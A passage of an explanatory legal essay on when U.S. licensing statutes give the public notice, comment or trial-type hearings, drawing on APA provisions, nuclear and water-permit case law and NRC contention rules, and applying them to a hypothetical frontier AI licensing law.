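# Statutes that add public hearings or comment to individual licensing and permitting decisions, and what a frontier AI licensing law would need to say

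## What does the public get by default when a federal agency grants a license?

U.S. federal agencies license many activities that the law otherwise forbids, such as operating a nuclear reactor, opening a national bank or selling a new drug. A license, which some statutes call a permit, is the agency's permission to a named applicant. The default procedures for licensing come from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 statute that also sets the terms on which courts review agency decisions. The APA alone gives people other than the applicant very little part in the decision, but Congress has sometimes given them more. Section 189(a) of the Atomic Energy Act provides for a hearing on a reactor license at the request of anyone whose interests the license may affect. The Clean Air Act requires a chance to comment before agencies issue many air permits, and the National Environmental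 Policy Act (NEPA) requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions, which include many licenses.

A law that licensed frontier AI models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available) would start from the same default. At its barest it might consist of two sentences:

> No person may deploy a covered AI model without a license from the Secretary. The Secretary shall issue a license on finding that the applicant's safety case shows acceptable risk.

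The clause is hypothetical. A safety case is a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose a developer files one, and a university researcher has test results suggesting the model's safeguards fail in a way the safety case never considers. The clause does not settle whether the Secretary must announce the application, read the researcher's results or hear her, so those duties depend on other law.

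### A license is an order, not a rule

The *Administrative Procedure Act* sorts most binding agency action into rulemaking and adjudication, and the general right to comment comes with rulemaking. The National Archives' text of the Act defines a "license" to include any agency permit, certificate, approval or "other form of permission." It defines an "order" as an agency's final disposition of a matter "other than rule making but including licensing," and "adjudication" as the process for formulating an order. So the Secretary who decides on the developer's application is adjudicating, even if nobody opposes it and no judge is involved.

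The definition of "rule" complicates this a little. It covers agency statements of "general or particular applicability and future effect," and it expressly includes approving "facilities, appliances, services" for the future. Permission to deploy one model is particular, applies to the future and arguably approves a service, so it could count as a rule. *Fair Procedure in Informal Adjudication* (Asimow, 2023), a report to the federal body that studies agency procedure, calls the definitions defectively drafted and quotes Antonin Scalia, then a law professor, recommending "benign disregard" of the central one. Courts mostly take a functional view instead. *Informal Administrative Adjudication* (Harrington and Sheffner, 2021), written for Congress, explains that under this view adjudication resolves a matter between specific parties, while rulemaking affects broad classes of unspecified people.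 On that view, and because the definition of an order includes licensing, the argument that a single license is a rule looks weak.

A licensing decision does not become a rule just because it has wide consequences. In *Neustar v. FCC* (2017), the Federal Communications Commission had picked a new company to run the system that lets people keep their phone numbers when they change carriers. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, held that the choice was properly an adjudication because it involved licensing and was mainly a choice between two bidders. The court reasoned that an order may shape policy and have general future effect without being a rulemaking. Asimow puts the approval of new drugs, dams, pipelines and power plants in the same group. Each of these decisions answers one party's application, though the health, environmental and economic effects fall on everyone.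 A decision to license a frontier model would belong in this group too.

The duty to take comments therefore does not apply to licensing. In rulemaking, section 553 of the APA requires an agency to publish notice of a proposed rule, let interested persons submit "written data, views, or arguments," and issue a concise statement of basis and purpose with the final rule. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Manual on the Administrative Procedure Act* (1947), the executive branch's early guide to the statute, also lists public participation in rulemaking among the Act's four basic purposes.

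The researcher would get her comment period if the Secretary proposed a regulation defining "acceptable risk" for all developers. But the clause does not require a regulation, and since *SEC v. Chenery* (1947) the Supreme Court has largely let agencies choose between general rules and case-by-case decisions. The Secretary could therefore define "acceptable" one license at a time without ever asking for public comment.

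### What sections 554, 555 and 558 leave

Section 554 determines when an agency must use formal adjudication, a trial-type proceeding with evidence, a presiding officer and a decision based only on the record. It applies only where a statute requires the agency to decide "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing." Lawyers have disputed for decades which other phrases come close enough, but the AI clause contains neither "hearing" nor "record," so it does not require a trial-type proceeding under any school of interpretation. Licensing under the clause would therefore be informal adjudication, the category for everything that isn't formal, which Harrington and Sheffner report includes the vast majority of federal agency adjudications.

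Bremer argues in *The Rediscovered Stages of Agency Adjudication* (2022) that this two-category reading misinterprets the Act. On her reading, Congress intended informal and formal *stages* of a single process, in which conferences and inspections resolve most cases and a statutory hearing requirement sends the few that remain to a formal hearing. If she is right, agencies owe more formal hearings than they now hold. This wouldn't help the researcher, though, because a statute must still require a hearing and the AI clause does not.

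Even if a licensing statute used the words that trigger a formal hearing, not everyone could take part. Section 554 entitles only "interested parties" to the hearing, and the APA defines a party as someone whom the agency has named or admitted, or who has a right to be admitted. Congress also exempted decisions that "rest solely on inspections, tests, or elections," and a Secretary who licensed models based only on evaluation scores might well invoke that exemption.

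Section 555 is more promising because it applies to informal adjudication and mentions outsiders. It lets an interested person "appear" before the agency, or the staff responsible for a matter, to raise an issue, but only as far as "the orderly conduct of public business permits." How much access this gives is unclear. Asimow notes that the 1947 manual describes it as a chance to confer with responsible officials, but that nobody has settled whether "appear" includes speaking or only submitting papers. In 2019, a federal district court in Virginia found that the Army had violated the provision by keeping one of two competing vendors out of an arbitration, but an appeals court reversed on other grounds. A vendor with a contract at stake is also a more obvious "interested person" than an academic with worrying data.

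The larger, practical problem is that section 555 does not require the Secretary to announce an application or publish the safety case, so the researcher can appear only if she happens to hear about it. If she does, and writes asking the Secretary to refuse the license, section 555(e) entitles her to prompt notice of any denial of her request and usually "a brief statement of the grounds." Courts enforce that right, but a short letter to the one person who wrote in is much less than a published answer to every significant point the public has raised. And since the duty applies to denials, it does not require the Secretary to give any reasons for granting the license.

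Section 558(c) tells agencies to handle license applications with due regard for the rights of "adversely affected persons," but the only proceedings it makes them complete are those required by other law, and here other law requires none. Its firmer protections belong to the licensee, in this case the developer. Before starting proceedings to withdraw a license, an agency must give the holder written notice of the problem and a chance to correct it, except in cases of willfulness or where public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. If the holder applies for renewal on time, a license for a continuing activity stays in force until the agency decides. The researcher has no comparable statutory protection against the license being granted.

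The Food and Drug Administration's review of new vaping products is a fair example of such a process. The agency weighs the benefit to adult smokers who want to quit against the risk of addicting young people, a question that matters to the public. Asimow describes the review as meetings with the applicant, an examination of the application and a detailed letter explaining the result.

### Why a court may not fill the gap

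The D.C. Circuit used to order agencies to improve their procedures when it found them unfair. It sent two nuclear licensing decisions back to the regulator, and in one of the cases it faulted the procedures behind a rule on the environmental effects of nuclear fuel, although the agency had met the APA's requirements for rulemaking. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this practice in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. NRDC* (1978). Without dissent, the Court held that the design of procedures was "basically to be left within the discretion of the agencies" (quoted in Beatson, *A British View of Vermont Yankee*), and it complained of "judicial intervention run riot" (quoted in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Vermont Yankee*).

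*Vermont Yankee* concerned rulemaking, for which section 553 at least sets minimum procedures. Until *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990), it was unsettled whether courts had more freedom to add procedures in informal adjudication, for which the Administrative Procedure Act prescribes much less. The Corporation, the federal insurer of private pensions, had taken over the pension plans of LTV, a bankrupt steelmaker. When LTV set up new plans that left its employees in much the same position as before, the insurer ordered it to take the old plans back. LTV estimated that the order could raise the insurer's claim in its bankruptcy from about $2 billion to more than $3 billion. An appeals court found the procedure inadequate because the insurer had not shown LTV the material it would rely on, given it an adequate chance to offer contrary evidence, or explained how it had applied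 its standards.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed because the appeals court had pointed to no provision in the pension statute or the APA that gave LTV those rights. Section 555 sets the minimal requirements for informal adjudication, and they do not include those rights. The result was harsh, since LTV was the company bound by the order, with perhaps a billion dollars at stake, and it still had no right to see the evidence and answer it. A member of the public is unlikely to have greater rights when an agency decides someone else's license.

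The Court still allows judges to set aside an arbitrary decision. To apply that test, they need to know why the agency acted, so they can send a case back for a fuller explanation. If the researcher could show the concrete injury that federal courts require of a plaintiff, she could use this to make the Secretary justify the grant, though the justification could be short. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the Court accepted a bank regulator's explanation for refusing a charter, which said little more than that the factors in favor were "not favorable."

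A reviewing court also normally considers only the material that was before the agency. If the researcher never sent the Secretary her test results because she did not know there was an application, the judge usually will not consider them, and she loses much of her case.

### Due process protects the applicant first

*LTV* did not address the Constitution, because the company had not invoked it. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law, and where it applies, neither Congress nor an agency can dispense with it. Asimow finds that the common core of due process in informal settings is adequate notice, a chance to confer or submit documents, and a statement of reasons.

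The developer has a good claim to these, certainly once it holds a license and the Secretary proposes to revoke it. The words "shall issue" may give even a first-time applicant an argument, because they suggest that a developer who meets the standard is owed a license. The researcher would find it harder to show what the government took from her, because any harm from the model would come from the developer's product and would fall on her along with everyone else.

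Harrington and Sheffner trace the underlying idea to two tax cases from Denver. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the Supreme Court required an oral hearing for property owners in one district who faced a particular tax. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), it required no hearing for an order that raised the taxable value of all property in the city. The Court explained that the *Londoner* owners were few and "exceptionally affected, in each case upon individual grounds." A license is not a citywide tax order, so the analogy is imperfect, but it suggests that the more widely a licensed system spreads its risks, the harder it is for any one person to claim a constitutional right to be heard about them.

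### Rights in a statute and rights in a regulation

Public participation can still come from the statute that creates the license or from the agency's regulations. Congress has required it by statute for hydropower dams, where Asimow describes public notice and repeated chances for written and oral input. Under its own regulations, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks, invites public comment on pending applications and holds a non-evidentiary hearing if it thinks one necessary. The AI clause would not stop the Secretary from adopting a similar regulation, and a conscientious Secretary probably would.

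While such a regulation is in effect, it binds the agency that wrote it. The Supreme Court established this in *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), but the treatise chapter *Adjudication* notes an exception for procedural rules that only give the agency a means of conducting its business. A lawyer for the Secretary would surely argue that a loosely worded invitation to comment falls within that exception.

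The deeper weakness is that the Secretary can repeal the regulation, perhaps without public comment. Section 553 exempts "rules of agency organization, procedure, or practice" from notice and comment, and the repeal of a comment period may fall within that exemption. The exemption's scope is uncertain. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *The Procedural and Practice Rule Exemption from the APA Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Requirements* (1992) quotes a description of the APA's exceptions as "enshrouded in considerable smog." A court would still expect the Secretary to acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but they would not have to be better than the reasons for the old policy.

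Only Congress can repeal a right written into a statute, though an agency may read it narrowly or honor it grudgingly, as far as the wording allows. According to Harrington and Sheffner, the procedures for informal adjudication come more often from agencies' own rules and guidance than from statutes. Much of the public's present access to licensing decisions may therefore last only as long as the agencies want it to.

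## Which statutory words produce a trial-type hearing, and which only a comment period?

Suppose Congress wants to give the researcher a right that the Secretary cannot repeal, so it amends the AI clause to allow a license only "after a hearing." She might get to testify and question the developer's engineers, or she might only get to submit her test results in writing, because courts have accepted both as a "hearing." Which she gets depends on the words Congress uses around "hearing" and, to some extent, on which court decides.

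The safest wording is the APA's own. A licensing statute that repeats section 554's phrase "on the record" leaves little to argue about. Congress did this for plants that enrich uranium. Judge Lipez, concurring in the First Circuit's *Citizens Awareness Network, Inc. v. United States of America* (2004), observed that nobody disputes the effect there. (The First Circuit is the federal appeals court for most of New England. Each such court's rulings bind only its own region.)

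Lipez also summarized formal adjudication as ten requirements. Among other things, an unbiased officer presides and may not discuss the case privately, and the party seeking the license carries the burden of proof. Parties may present evidence, and may cross-examine witnesses where "a full and true disclosure of the facts" requires it. The agency must decide on the record alone and give findings and reasons on every material issue. That limit to the record may matter more to the researcher than cross-examination, because it would stop the Secretary from licensing the model based on a private briefing that the researcher had no chance to answer.

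### "After hearing" in a rulemaking

The leading case on a statute that says only "hearing" is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway Co.* (1973). The Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated railroads, had set industry-wide daily rates for the use of freight cars under a statute that let it establish such rules "after hearing." The Commission accepted written submissions from the railroads but refused their requests for oral hearings, and a district court ruled that the refusal had prejudiced them. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that "after hearing" did not trigger the APA's formal procedures.

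In a rulemaking, a statutory "hearing" can amount to a comment period. The decision did not settle whether the same is true of a license. The Commission had not singled out any railroad, and the Court, drawing on the Denver tax case *Bi-Metallic*, treated the rates as a legislative type of judgment. A licensing agency decides about one applicant and usually has to find facts about it, so lawyers have a reason to argue that "hearing" means more in licensing.

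### Does silence mean a formal hearing?

That argument succeeded in the First Circuit's *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League v. Costle* (1978). Public Service Company of New Hampshire planned a nuclear power station at Seabrook that would return cooling water to the sea 39 degrees Fahrenheit warmer than it came in. The company needed a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and an exemption from the agency's heat standards. The Clean Water Act required an opportunity for a "public hearing" on both, but did not mention a record.

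EPA held a trial-type hearing, after which its regional head denied the application. The company appealed to the agency's national Administrator, who had six in-house advisers review the evidence. He also asked the company for more information about its plan to periodically flush the intake system with 120-degree water to kill any organisms living there. Environmental groups requested a hearing on the new material. The Administrator denied their request and approved the plan.

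Whether he could do that depended on whether the APA's formal procedures applied. The court held that they did, based on the kind of decision Congress had in mind, and rejected the company's argument that only the exact words "on the record" trigger them. EPA had to make specific findings about one applicant's discharge, on facts the parties sharply disputed. Without a record, the court reasoned, an agency could decide the fate of an estuary on evidence a reviewing judge would never see.

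The court also relied on the Justice Department's 1947 manual, under which a statute that requires a hearing in an adjudication ordinarily implies a decision based on the evidence at that hearing. The court therefore presumed that an adjudicatory hearing subject to judicial review must be on the record unless the statute indicated otherwise.

This mattered at Seabrook, where the company's evidence on marine species' tolerance of heat was thin. The advisers had filled the gap from scientific literature outside the record, and the Administrator had relied on them. The court found that this violated the APA because agency staff were supplying what the company had failed to prove. It also held that an opportunity to submit documents is not a "public hearing," although it would not require a new hearing on the flushing data if the Administrator concluded that cross-examination would serve no purpose.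 *Seacoast* would be very useful to an opponent of an AI license if the Secretary's staff had supplemented a weak safety case with their own undisclosed tests.

Two other appeals courts had reached the same result on water permits in 1977, the Seventh Circuit in *United States Steel Corp. v. Train* and the Ninth Circuit in *Marathon Oil Company v. Environmental Protection Agency*. But the Seventh Circuit took a different approach to nuclear materials.

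*City of West Chicago, Ill. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*, a 1983 Seventh Circuit case, concerned a closed mill where Kerr-McGee had produced thorium, a radioactive metal, and where about 5 million cubic feet of contaminated waste remained. In 1981 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) amended the company's license to let it demolish six buildings and take back contaminated material that had been used as landfill elsewhere. The city sued, saying it had received no notice and so could not request a hearing. A district judge temporarily stopped the work and ordered the NRC to give notice and consider any hearing request. The NRC then reviewed the city's written submissions, addressed its objections in an order, refused a trial-type hearing and issued the amendment.

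Section 189(a) of the Atomic Energy Act requires only "a hearing." When a city sought oral testimony and cross-examination, the Seventh Circuit held that an exchange of papers was enough. According to the student guide Casebriefs, the APA's formal hearing requirement applies only if Congress makes its intent clear.

*Seacoast* and *West Chicago* therefore treat a statute's silence about formal hearings in opposite ways. The First Circuit, in *Seacoast*, had stronger evidence of how government lawyers understood "hearing" when the APA was new. The Seventh Circuit's rule in *West Chicago* is easier for drafters to work with, since Congress can add "on the record" if it wants a formal proceeding. The stakes were also lower in *West Chicago*, which involved an order to demolish six buildings, than in *Seacoast*, which involved a power station's permanent effect on an estuary. The Seventh Circuit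 expressly distinguished materials licenses from reactor licenses.

The city received something close to a comment period with one commenter. That was still more than the researcher would get under the original AI clause, because the NRC had to consider the city's objections and answered them in its order. Without the district judge's order, the city would have received nothing, because it did not know about the application.

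### Courts defer to the agency's choice

In 1984 the Supreme Court held in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* that courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administered, even if they would have read it differently. This let agencies, rather than courts, choose among reasonable readings of an ambiguous "hearing" requirement.

The D.C. Circuit applied this to the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, which governs hazardous waste, in *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1989). Under the statute, a company that EPA ordered to clean up a leak had the right to a "public hearing." If the order carried no penalties or suspension, EPA let the company submit written material and make an oral presentation, but not cross-examine witnesses. An agency lawyer with no previous connection to the case presided.

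The same two words, in the same subsection, already governed hearings on penalties, where EPA did use formal procedures. EPA explained that penalty cases depend on what someone did in the past, while cleanup orders mostly raise technical and policy questions that officials can resolve from documents. The court found this a reasonable basis for using different procedures. It did not accept EPA's other justification, the need for speed, because the remarks in Congress that EPA cited concerned a different delay.

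To reach that result, the D.C. Circuit had to abandon a presumption much like the one in *Seacoast*. It had stated the presumption in a footnote to a reactor case, which the Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1984) summarizes. In that case, the court refused to let the NRC license reactors without a hearing on the results of emergency preparedness exercises. That holding concerned whether the agency could leave a material issue out of the hearing altogether. On the separate question of formality, *Chemical Waste* established that the court would presume nothing either way and would let the agency resolve the ambiguity first. All the court's judges approved that passage. The opinion also suggested that an agency might not reasonably read "hearing on the record" to permit informal procedures, which gives drafters another reason to prefer those words.

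The First Circuit gave up its presumption in *Dominion Energy Brayton Point, LLC v. Johnson* (2006). This time the power company wanted the formal hearing. Dominion's plant in Somerset, Massachusetts, discharged warm cooling water into Mount Hope Bay, and in 2003 EPA proposed a new permit without the heat exemption that the plant had requested. EPA had accepted the 1970s decisions and written formal hearings into its water permit regulations, but it had removed them in 2000, so it refused to hold a formal hearing for Dominion. Dominion responded that *Seacoast* had interpreted the same statutory words.

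Building on *Chevron*, the Supreme Court held in *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X* (2005) that an agency's reasonable reading of a statute could displace an earlier court's reading unless that court had found the statute unambiguous. The judges in *Seacoast* had used a presumption because they found no clear sign of what Congress intended, so the First Circuit deferred to EPA. It quoted the statement in *Florida East Coast* that "hearing" has "a host of meanings," and noted that Dominion had conceded EPA's reading was reasonable.

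The water permit decisions are still inconsistent across the country. *Marathon Oil* formally remains in effect in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the West Coast, according to an update to Lewis & Clark Law School's casebook *Administrative Procedure & Practice*.

Jordan (2009), in *Chevron and Hearing Rights*, objects that the D.C. and First Circuits accepted deference on this question "without thorough analysis." The criticism has force because section 554 belongs to the APA, which no single agency administers, and courts did not defer to agencies on such statutes even under *Chevron*. When Dominion made a related argument, the First Circuit replied that EPA was interpreting "public hearing" in the Clean Water Act. That is true, but the phrase triggers formal procedures only if it satisfies section 554, so a court must interpret the APA as well.

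### What an "opportunity" requires

The phrase "opportunity for public hearing" can also allow an agency to hold no hearing. EPA extended the permit of the Hyperion Wastewater Treatment Plant in Los Angeles by two and a half years without holding one. The Ninth Circuit sent the matter back to the agency, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Pacific Legal Found. v. Costle* (1978).

In *Costle v. Pacific Legal Foundation* (1980), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Clean Water Act does not require a public hearing every time EPA proposes to issue or modify a permit (Environmental Law Reporter, *High Court Validates EPA's Procedures for NPDES Hearings*, 1980). EPA could meet the Act's hearing requirement by giving notice and a chance to request a hearing.

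The ruling makes sense for routine permits that nobody opposes. Under an AI law with the same wording, the researcher would have to see the notice and file a request to start the process. If the statute did not specify what a request must contain, the Secretary would probably decide that by regulation. With the wording "The Secretary shall hold a public hearing," she would not have to request one, but the form of the hearing would remain unsettled.

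### How formal must a reactor hearing be?

Section 189(a) also governs power reactors, and for about four decades the NRC and its predecessor agency read it to require formal hearings in reactor cases. In 1999 the NRC's general counsel concluded that it did not require them. The NRC has argued that when Congress provides for "a hearing" without adding "on the record," the legal presumption is that an informal hearing is enough. In 2004 the agency replaced court-style discovery in most reactor cases with mandatory disclosure of certain documents, and assigned the questioning of witnesses mainly to the hearing officer. Public interest groups, supported by five states, challenged the change in *Citizens Awareness*.

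The First Circuit upheld the new rules without deciding whether section 189(a) requires an on-the-record hearing, because it found that they met the APA's minimum for formal adjudication. The APA gives parties no explicit right to discovery and guarantees cross-examination only as far as a full disclosure of the facts requires. The NRC had assured the court that its test for allowing cross-examination meant the same thing. The judges warned that if the agency later refused cross-examination where it was needed, their decision would not protect the rules from a new challenge.

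The opinion lists other appeals courts that had avoided the same question. Lipez was exasperated that the NRC had spent years arguing for an exemption it turned out not to need, and he wrote that its victory should prompt "self-examination rather than jubilation." Public Citizen, one of the groups that lost, says the case still forced the agency to make concessions.

The case shows that the label "trial-type" can mislead anyone drafting a licensing law. If a statute included the words "on the record" and the Secretary admitted the researcher as a party, the researcher would get a decision based on evidence she could see and answer, but those words alone would not entitle her to demand the developer's internal test results before the hearing.

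### What changed when deference ended

The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron*, so judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves. *Loper Bright 2.0* (Kezele 2026), an article for a law-firm network, quotes the majority's description of any other reading: "if it is not the best, it is not permissible." *Dominion* is hard to reconcile with that rule. The judges in that case said the *Seacoast* court had adopted what it "sensibly thought was the best construction," but they set that construction aside because EPA preferred another.

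*Dominion* and *Chemical Waste* remain good law even though *Chevron* has been overruled. The Supreme Court said it was not calling earlier decisions into question merely because they had relied on deference, so anyone who wants to overturn the EPA procedures that those two cases upheld will need a further reason. In the Ninth Circuit, though, an opponent of a water permit can rely on *Marathon Oil*, which reached its result without deferring to EPA.

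A new licensing statute would have no such decision protecting it. If the Secretary read "after a hearing" in the AI law to mean written comments, a challenger could revive the reasoning of *Seacoast*. The 1947 manual would help the challenger because it dates from the year after the APA. So would Bremer's historical account, under which a statutory hearing requirement leads to a formal hearing. In the D.C. Circuit, the challenger would still face the rule against presuming formality, but the court adopted that rule because *Chevron* left the choice to the agency, and *Chevron* has since been overruled.

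The Secretary would have good answers. *Florida East Coast* and *West Chicago* are older than *Chevron* and do not depend on it. Congress has also had decades to learn that the words "on the record" produce a trial-type hearing. It used them in the Atomic Energy Act's provision on uranium enrichment but never added them to section 189(a), and courts usually presume that a difference in wording within one statute is deliberate. A bare "hearing" in a new licensing law would probably lead to years of litigation, and neither side could be very confident of winning.

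Under *Loper Bright*, courts may still give particular respect to an agency's reading of a statute if the agency adopted it close to enactment and has held it consistently since. This may favor the NRC's opponents in reactor cases, because the early and long-held view was that the hearings had to be formal. But winning would gain them little if other courts agree with the First Circuit that the present rules already meet the minimum requirements for a formal hearing.

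Congress can still deliberately leave the choice to an agency. CAELP's *Administrative Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a summary from an environmental law center, states that statutes may lawfully delegate discretion and that courts then check whether the agency stayed within its limits and acted reasonably. Courts are still working out how to recognize such a delegation. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2025), an advocacy group, considers the Tenth Circuit's *Rangel-Fuentes v. Bondi* (2025) a guide for doing so. That case concerned relief from deportation, so it applies to licensing hearings only by analogy.

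If the AI law promised "a hearing under procedures the Secretary prescribes," the Secretary could probably limit the hearing to an exchange of papers, almost as freely as EPA could under *Chevron*. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*, written for Congress, Barczewski (2024) writes that lawmakers may respond to *Loper Bright* with more specific statutes or more express delegations. A specific statute could guarantee the researcher's hearing, while an express delegation could let the Secretary decide what form the hearing takes.

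### The wordings compared

| Statutory wording | Procedure it has produced | How settled |
|---|---|---|
| A hearing "on the record" (APA section 554; uranium enrichment plants) | Formal adjudication | Settled |
| "After hearing," in a rulemaking (Interstate Commerce Act) | Written submissions | Settled by the Supreme Court in 1973 |
| "A hearing" on request, for a nuclear materials license (Atomic Energy Act, section 189(a)) | Written submissions and a written decision | Settled in the Seventh Circuit, without reliance on *Chevron* |
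| "A hearing" on request, for a reactor license (the same section) | A streamlined hearing that meets the formal minimum | The First Circuit upheld the procedure; whether the Act requires formality is open |
| "Opportunity for public hearing," as to whether a hearing must take place (Clean Water Act) | Notice and a chance to request a hearing | Settled by the Supreme Court in 1980 |
| "Opportunity for public hearing," as to its form (Clean Water Act) | Formal hearings until 2000, informal procedures since | The First Circuit upheld informality by deferring to EPA; the Ninth Circuit's contrary decision formally stands |
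| "Public hearing" (Resource Conservation and Recovery Act) | Formal hearings on penalties; informal oral hearings on some cleanup orders | The D.C. Circuit upheld the informal hearings by deferring to EPA |
| "A hearing," in a new licensing statute | None yet | Open since *Loper Bright* |
| No mention of a hearing | Informal adjudication under section 555 | Settled |

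## How does an outsider contest a reactor license under the Atomic Energy Act?

Courts have not settled what form a reactor hearing must take, but section 189(a) of the Atomic Energy Act is more definite about who can demand one. Under paragraph (1)(A), the NRC must grant a hearing when "any person whose interest may be affected" by a licensing proceeding asks for one, and it "shall admit any such person as a party." A similar provision in an AI licensing law would help the researcher in the AI example. In practice, the NRC requires much more from a petitioner than an interest and a request, and the courts have mostly allowed this.

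### What the sentence promises

The right to a hearing covers proceedings "for the granting, suspending, revoking, or amending of any license or construction permit." It also covers transfers of control and rules about what licensees do, though the D.C. Circuit decided in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968) that a comment period satisfies the hearing requirement for rules. Courts read the list closely. When the NRC let the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts restart after a shutdown of more than two years, the state wanted a hearing, but the First Circuit held in *Massachusetts v. NRC* (1989) that a restart was not one of the listed proceedings.

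The Act defines "person" broadly to include companies, associations, states and cities as well as individuals, but it entitles them to a hearing only if the *proceeding* may affect their interest. In *Bellotti v. NRC* (1983), the agency had ordered the owner of the Pilgrim nuclear plant to improve the plant's management, and the Massachusetts attorney general asked for a hearing because he thought the order too weak. The NRC answered that the proceeding would decide only whether the order should stand, so it did not affect someone who wanted a tougher one. The D.C. Circuit agreed. An agency can therefore shrink the group of people entitled to be heard by defining its proceeding narrowly. That is harder to do with an application for a new reactor, where the question is whether the plant should exist at all.

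Admission "as a party" matters most after the NRC has decided, because the statute on judicial review of NRC licenses lets only a "party aggrieved" sue. The Supreme Court read those words strictly in *NRC v. Texas* (2025). The NRC had licensed a private company to store spent nuclear fuel in west Texas. Texas had written to oppose the plan but never asked to intervene, while Fasken, a local land and minerals company, had asked and the NRC had refused. The Court held, six to three, that neither could challenge the license because neither had become a party. Fasken could contest only the refusal to admit it, which it had already done without success. If an AI law copied that review provision and gave the public only a comment period, the researcher could not sue over the license, however good her comments were.

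To get a hearing, a petitioner must have standing, which is how the NRC reads "interest" in section 189(a), and must offer at least one admissible contention, meaning a specific, supported objection. The second requirement is not in the text of section 189(a), which says the agency "shall grant a hearing upon the request." The D.C. Circuit nevertheless held in *BPI v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1974) that a hearing is not automatic, and let the NRC's predecessor require petitioners to first specify the issues they wanted heard. The decision is ten years older than *Chevron*, so the end of *Chevron* deference does not obviously weaken it.

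### Notice, deadline and standing

Suppose a company applies for a permit to build a reactor of a new design beside a river, and a farmer lives 12 miles downstream. To contest the permit, the farmer must follow the NRC's procedural regulations, 10 CFR Part 2. The agency published a revised version on November 3, 2026, which applies to proceedings it announces on or after December 3, including this one.

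The NRC posts the public parts of the application online and publishes a notice of the opportunity for a hearing in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. The farmer then has 60 days to file a petition with his contentions complete. If the NRC has withheld parts of the application as sensitive, its notices have usually given would-be parties only ten days to ask for access. If he raises a new objection after the 60-day deadline, he must establish good cause by showing that he filed it promptly and that it rests on information that was not available earlier and differs materially from what was available.

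The NRC uses the courts' test for standing. The farmer needs a concrete injury that the license could cause and that a decision in his favor could prevent, and his interest must be of a kind the Act protects. Showing how radiation might reach his fields would take an expert, so the agency presumes that people who live within about 50 miles of a proposed power reactor have standing. The farmer then has to do little more than say where he lives. An environmental group can rely on a member who lives within that distance and authorizes the group to act for him. A state, county or tribe with the site inside its boundaries does not have to show standing. The 50-mile figure comes from the agency's past decisions, and for licenses with smaller hazards the NRC uses a shorter distance or makes no presumption based on distance.

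This presumption makes sense because a reactor accident spreads outward from a fixed place, but a deployed AI model has no such place. If an AI law borrowed the phrase "interest may be affected" and added nothing, the researcher would again have to prove a personal injury from a risk she shares with everybody.

The NRC can also refuse a hearing to people whose interest it concludes the Act does not protect. Envirocare, a waste disposal company, asked for hearings when the NRC let two competitors take in radioactive waste, and the agency refused on the ground that the Act does not protect a competitor's commercial interest. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Envirocare of Utah v. NRC* (1999), but it deferred to the NRC's reading of "interest" under *Chevron*, and the statute's wording has no exception for competitors. The decision is binding for now, though a court interpreting the statute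 afresh might well disagree with it.

### What makes a contention admissible

Section 2.309(f)(1) of the regulations lists six things that every contention must contain, plus a seventh that applies only to hearings held shortly before certain finished reactors start up. The table applies the six general requirements to two invented contentions that the farmer might write. The first is based on a real legal requirement in the NRC's design criteria, which make applicants consider the most severe natural events recorded around the site and add a margin for the limits of the data.

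| What the petitioner must supply | Contention A: the flood analysis omits the 2024 flood | Contention B: climate change makes the river too dangerous for a reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A specific statement of the issue | The safety report takes a 1997 flood as the worst on record, although the 2024 flood was higher | A general worry, with no particular error |
| A brief explanation of its basis | The river gauge shows a 2024 peak four feet above the 1997 one | Floods are getting worse in many places |
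| An issue within the scope of the proceeding | The safety of this design at this site | The site is within scope; climate policy is not |
| An issue material to a finding the NRC must make | The design criteria require the worst recorded events | None identified |
| Supporting facts or expert opinion, with references | Gauge records and a hydrologist's statement that the water would reach the backup generators | A newspaper article |
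| A genuine dispute with the application, citing the parts at issue | Cites the pages of the safety report that rely on 1997 | Never mentions the application |

A board would probably admit the first contention and reject the second. Admitting the first would mean only that the company has something to answer, not that the hydrologist is right. The farmer could not save the second contention by arguing that the NRC's flood standard is too weak, because another regulation, section 2.335, bars challenges to NRC rules in a licensing case unless the agency grants a waiver. He could instead petition for a new rule, which could take years.

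After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, an NRC task force recommended safety changes. Opponents of two new reactors at the Vogtle site in Georgia relied on its report to demand a new environmental study. The NRC rejected the demand because they had not connected the report to any particular environmental effect at Vogtle, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that decision in *Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League v. NRC* (2013).

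Contention A is also weak because it is a "contention of omission," an objection that something required is missing, so the company can defeat it by adding the 2024 flood to its analysis. If the farmer thinks the added analysis is wrong, he must file a new contention about its adequacy, with new support. The November rule now requires petitioners to label each contention as one of adequacy or omission and to identify the legal requirement behind it, as a law-firm summary in the National Law Review explains. The NRC regards these changes as refinements, but having to identify the legal requirement could still be an obstacle for a petitioner without a lawyer who has found a real defect and does not know which regulation it breaches.

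The farmer can meet the sixth element by citing the pages he disputes because the safety report is public. An AI law could easily leave out a requirement to publish the developer's safety case. If the safety case stayed confidential, the researcher could not meet the sixth element, and she would have no practical way to request the hearing the law provides.

### Can the NRC keep a material issue out of the hearing?

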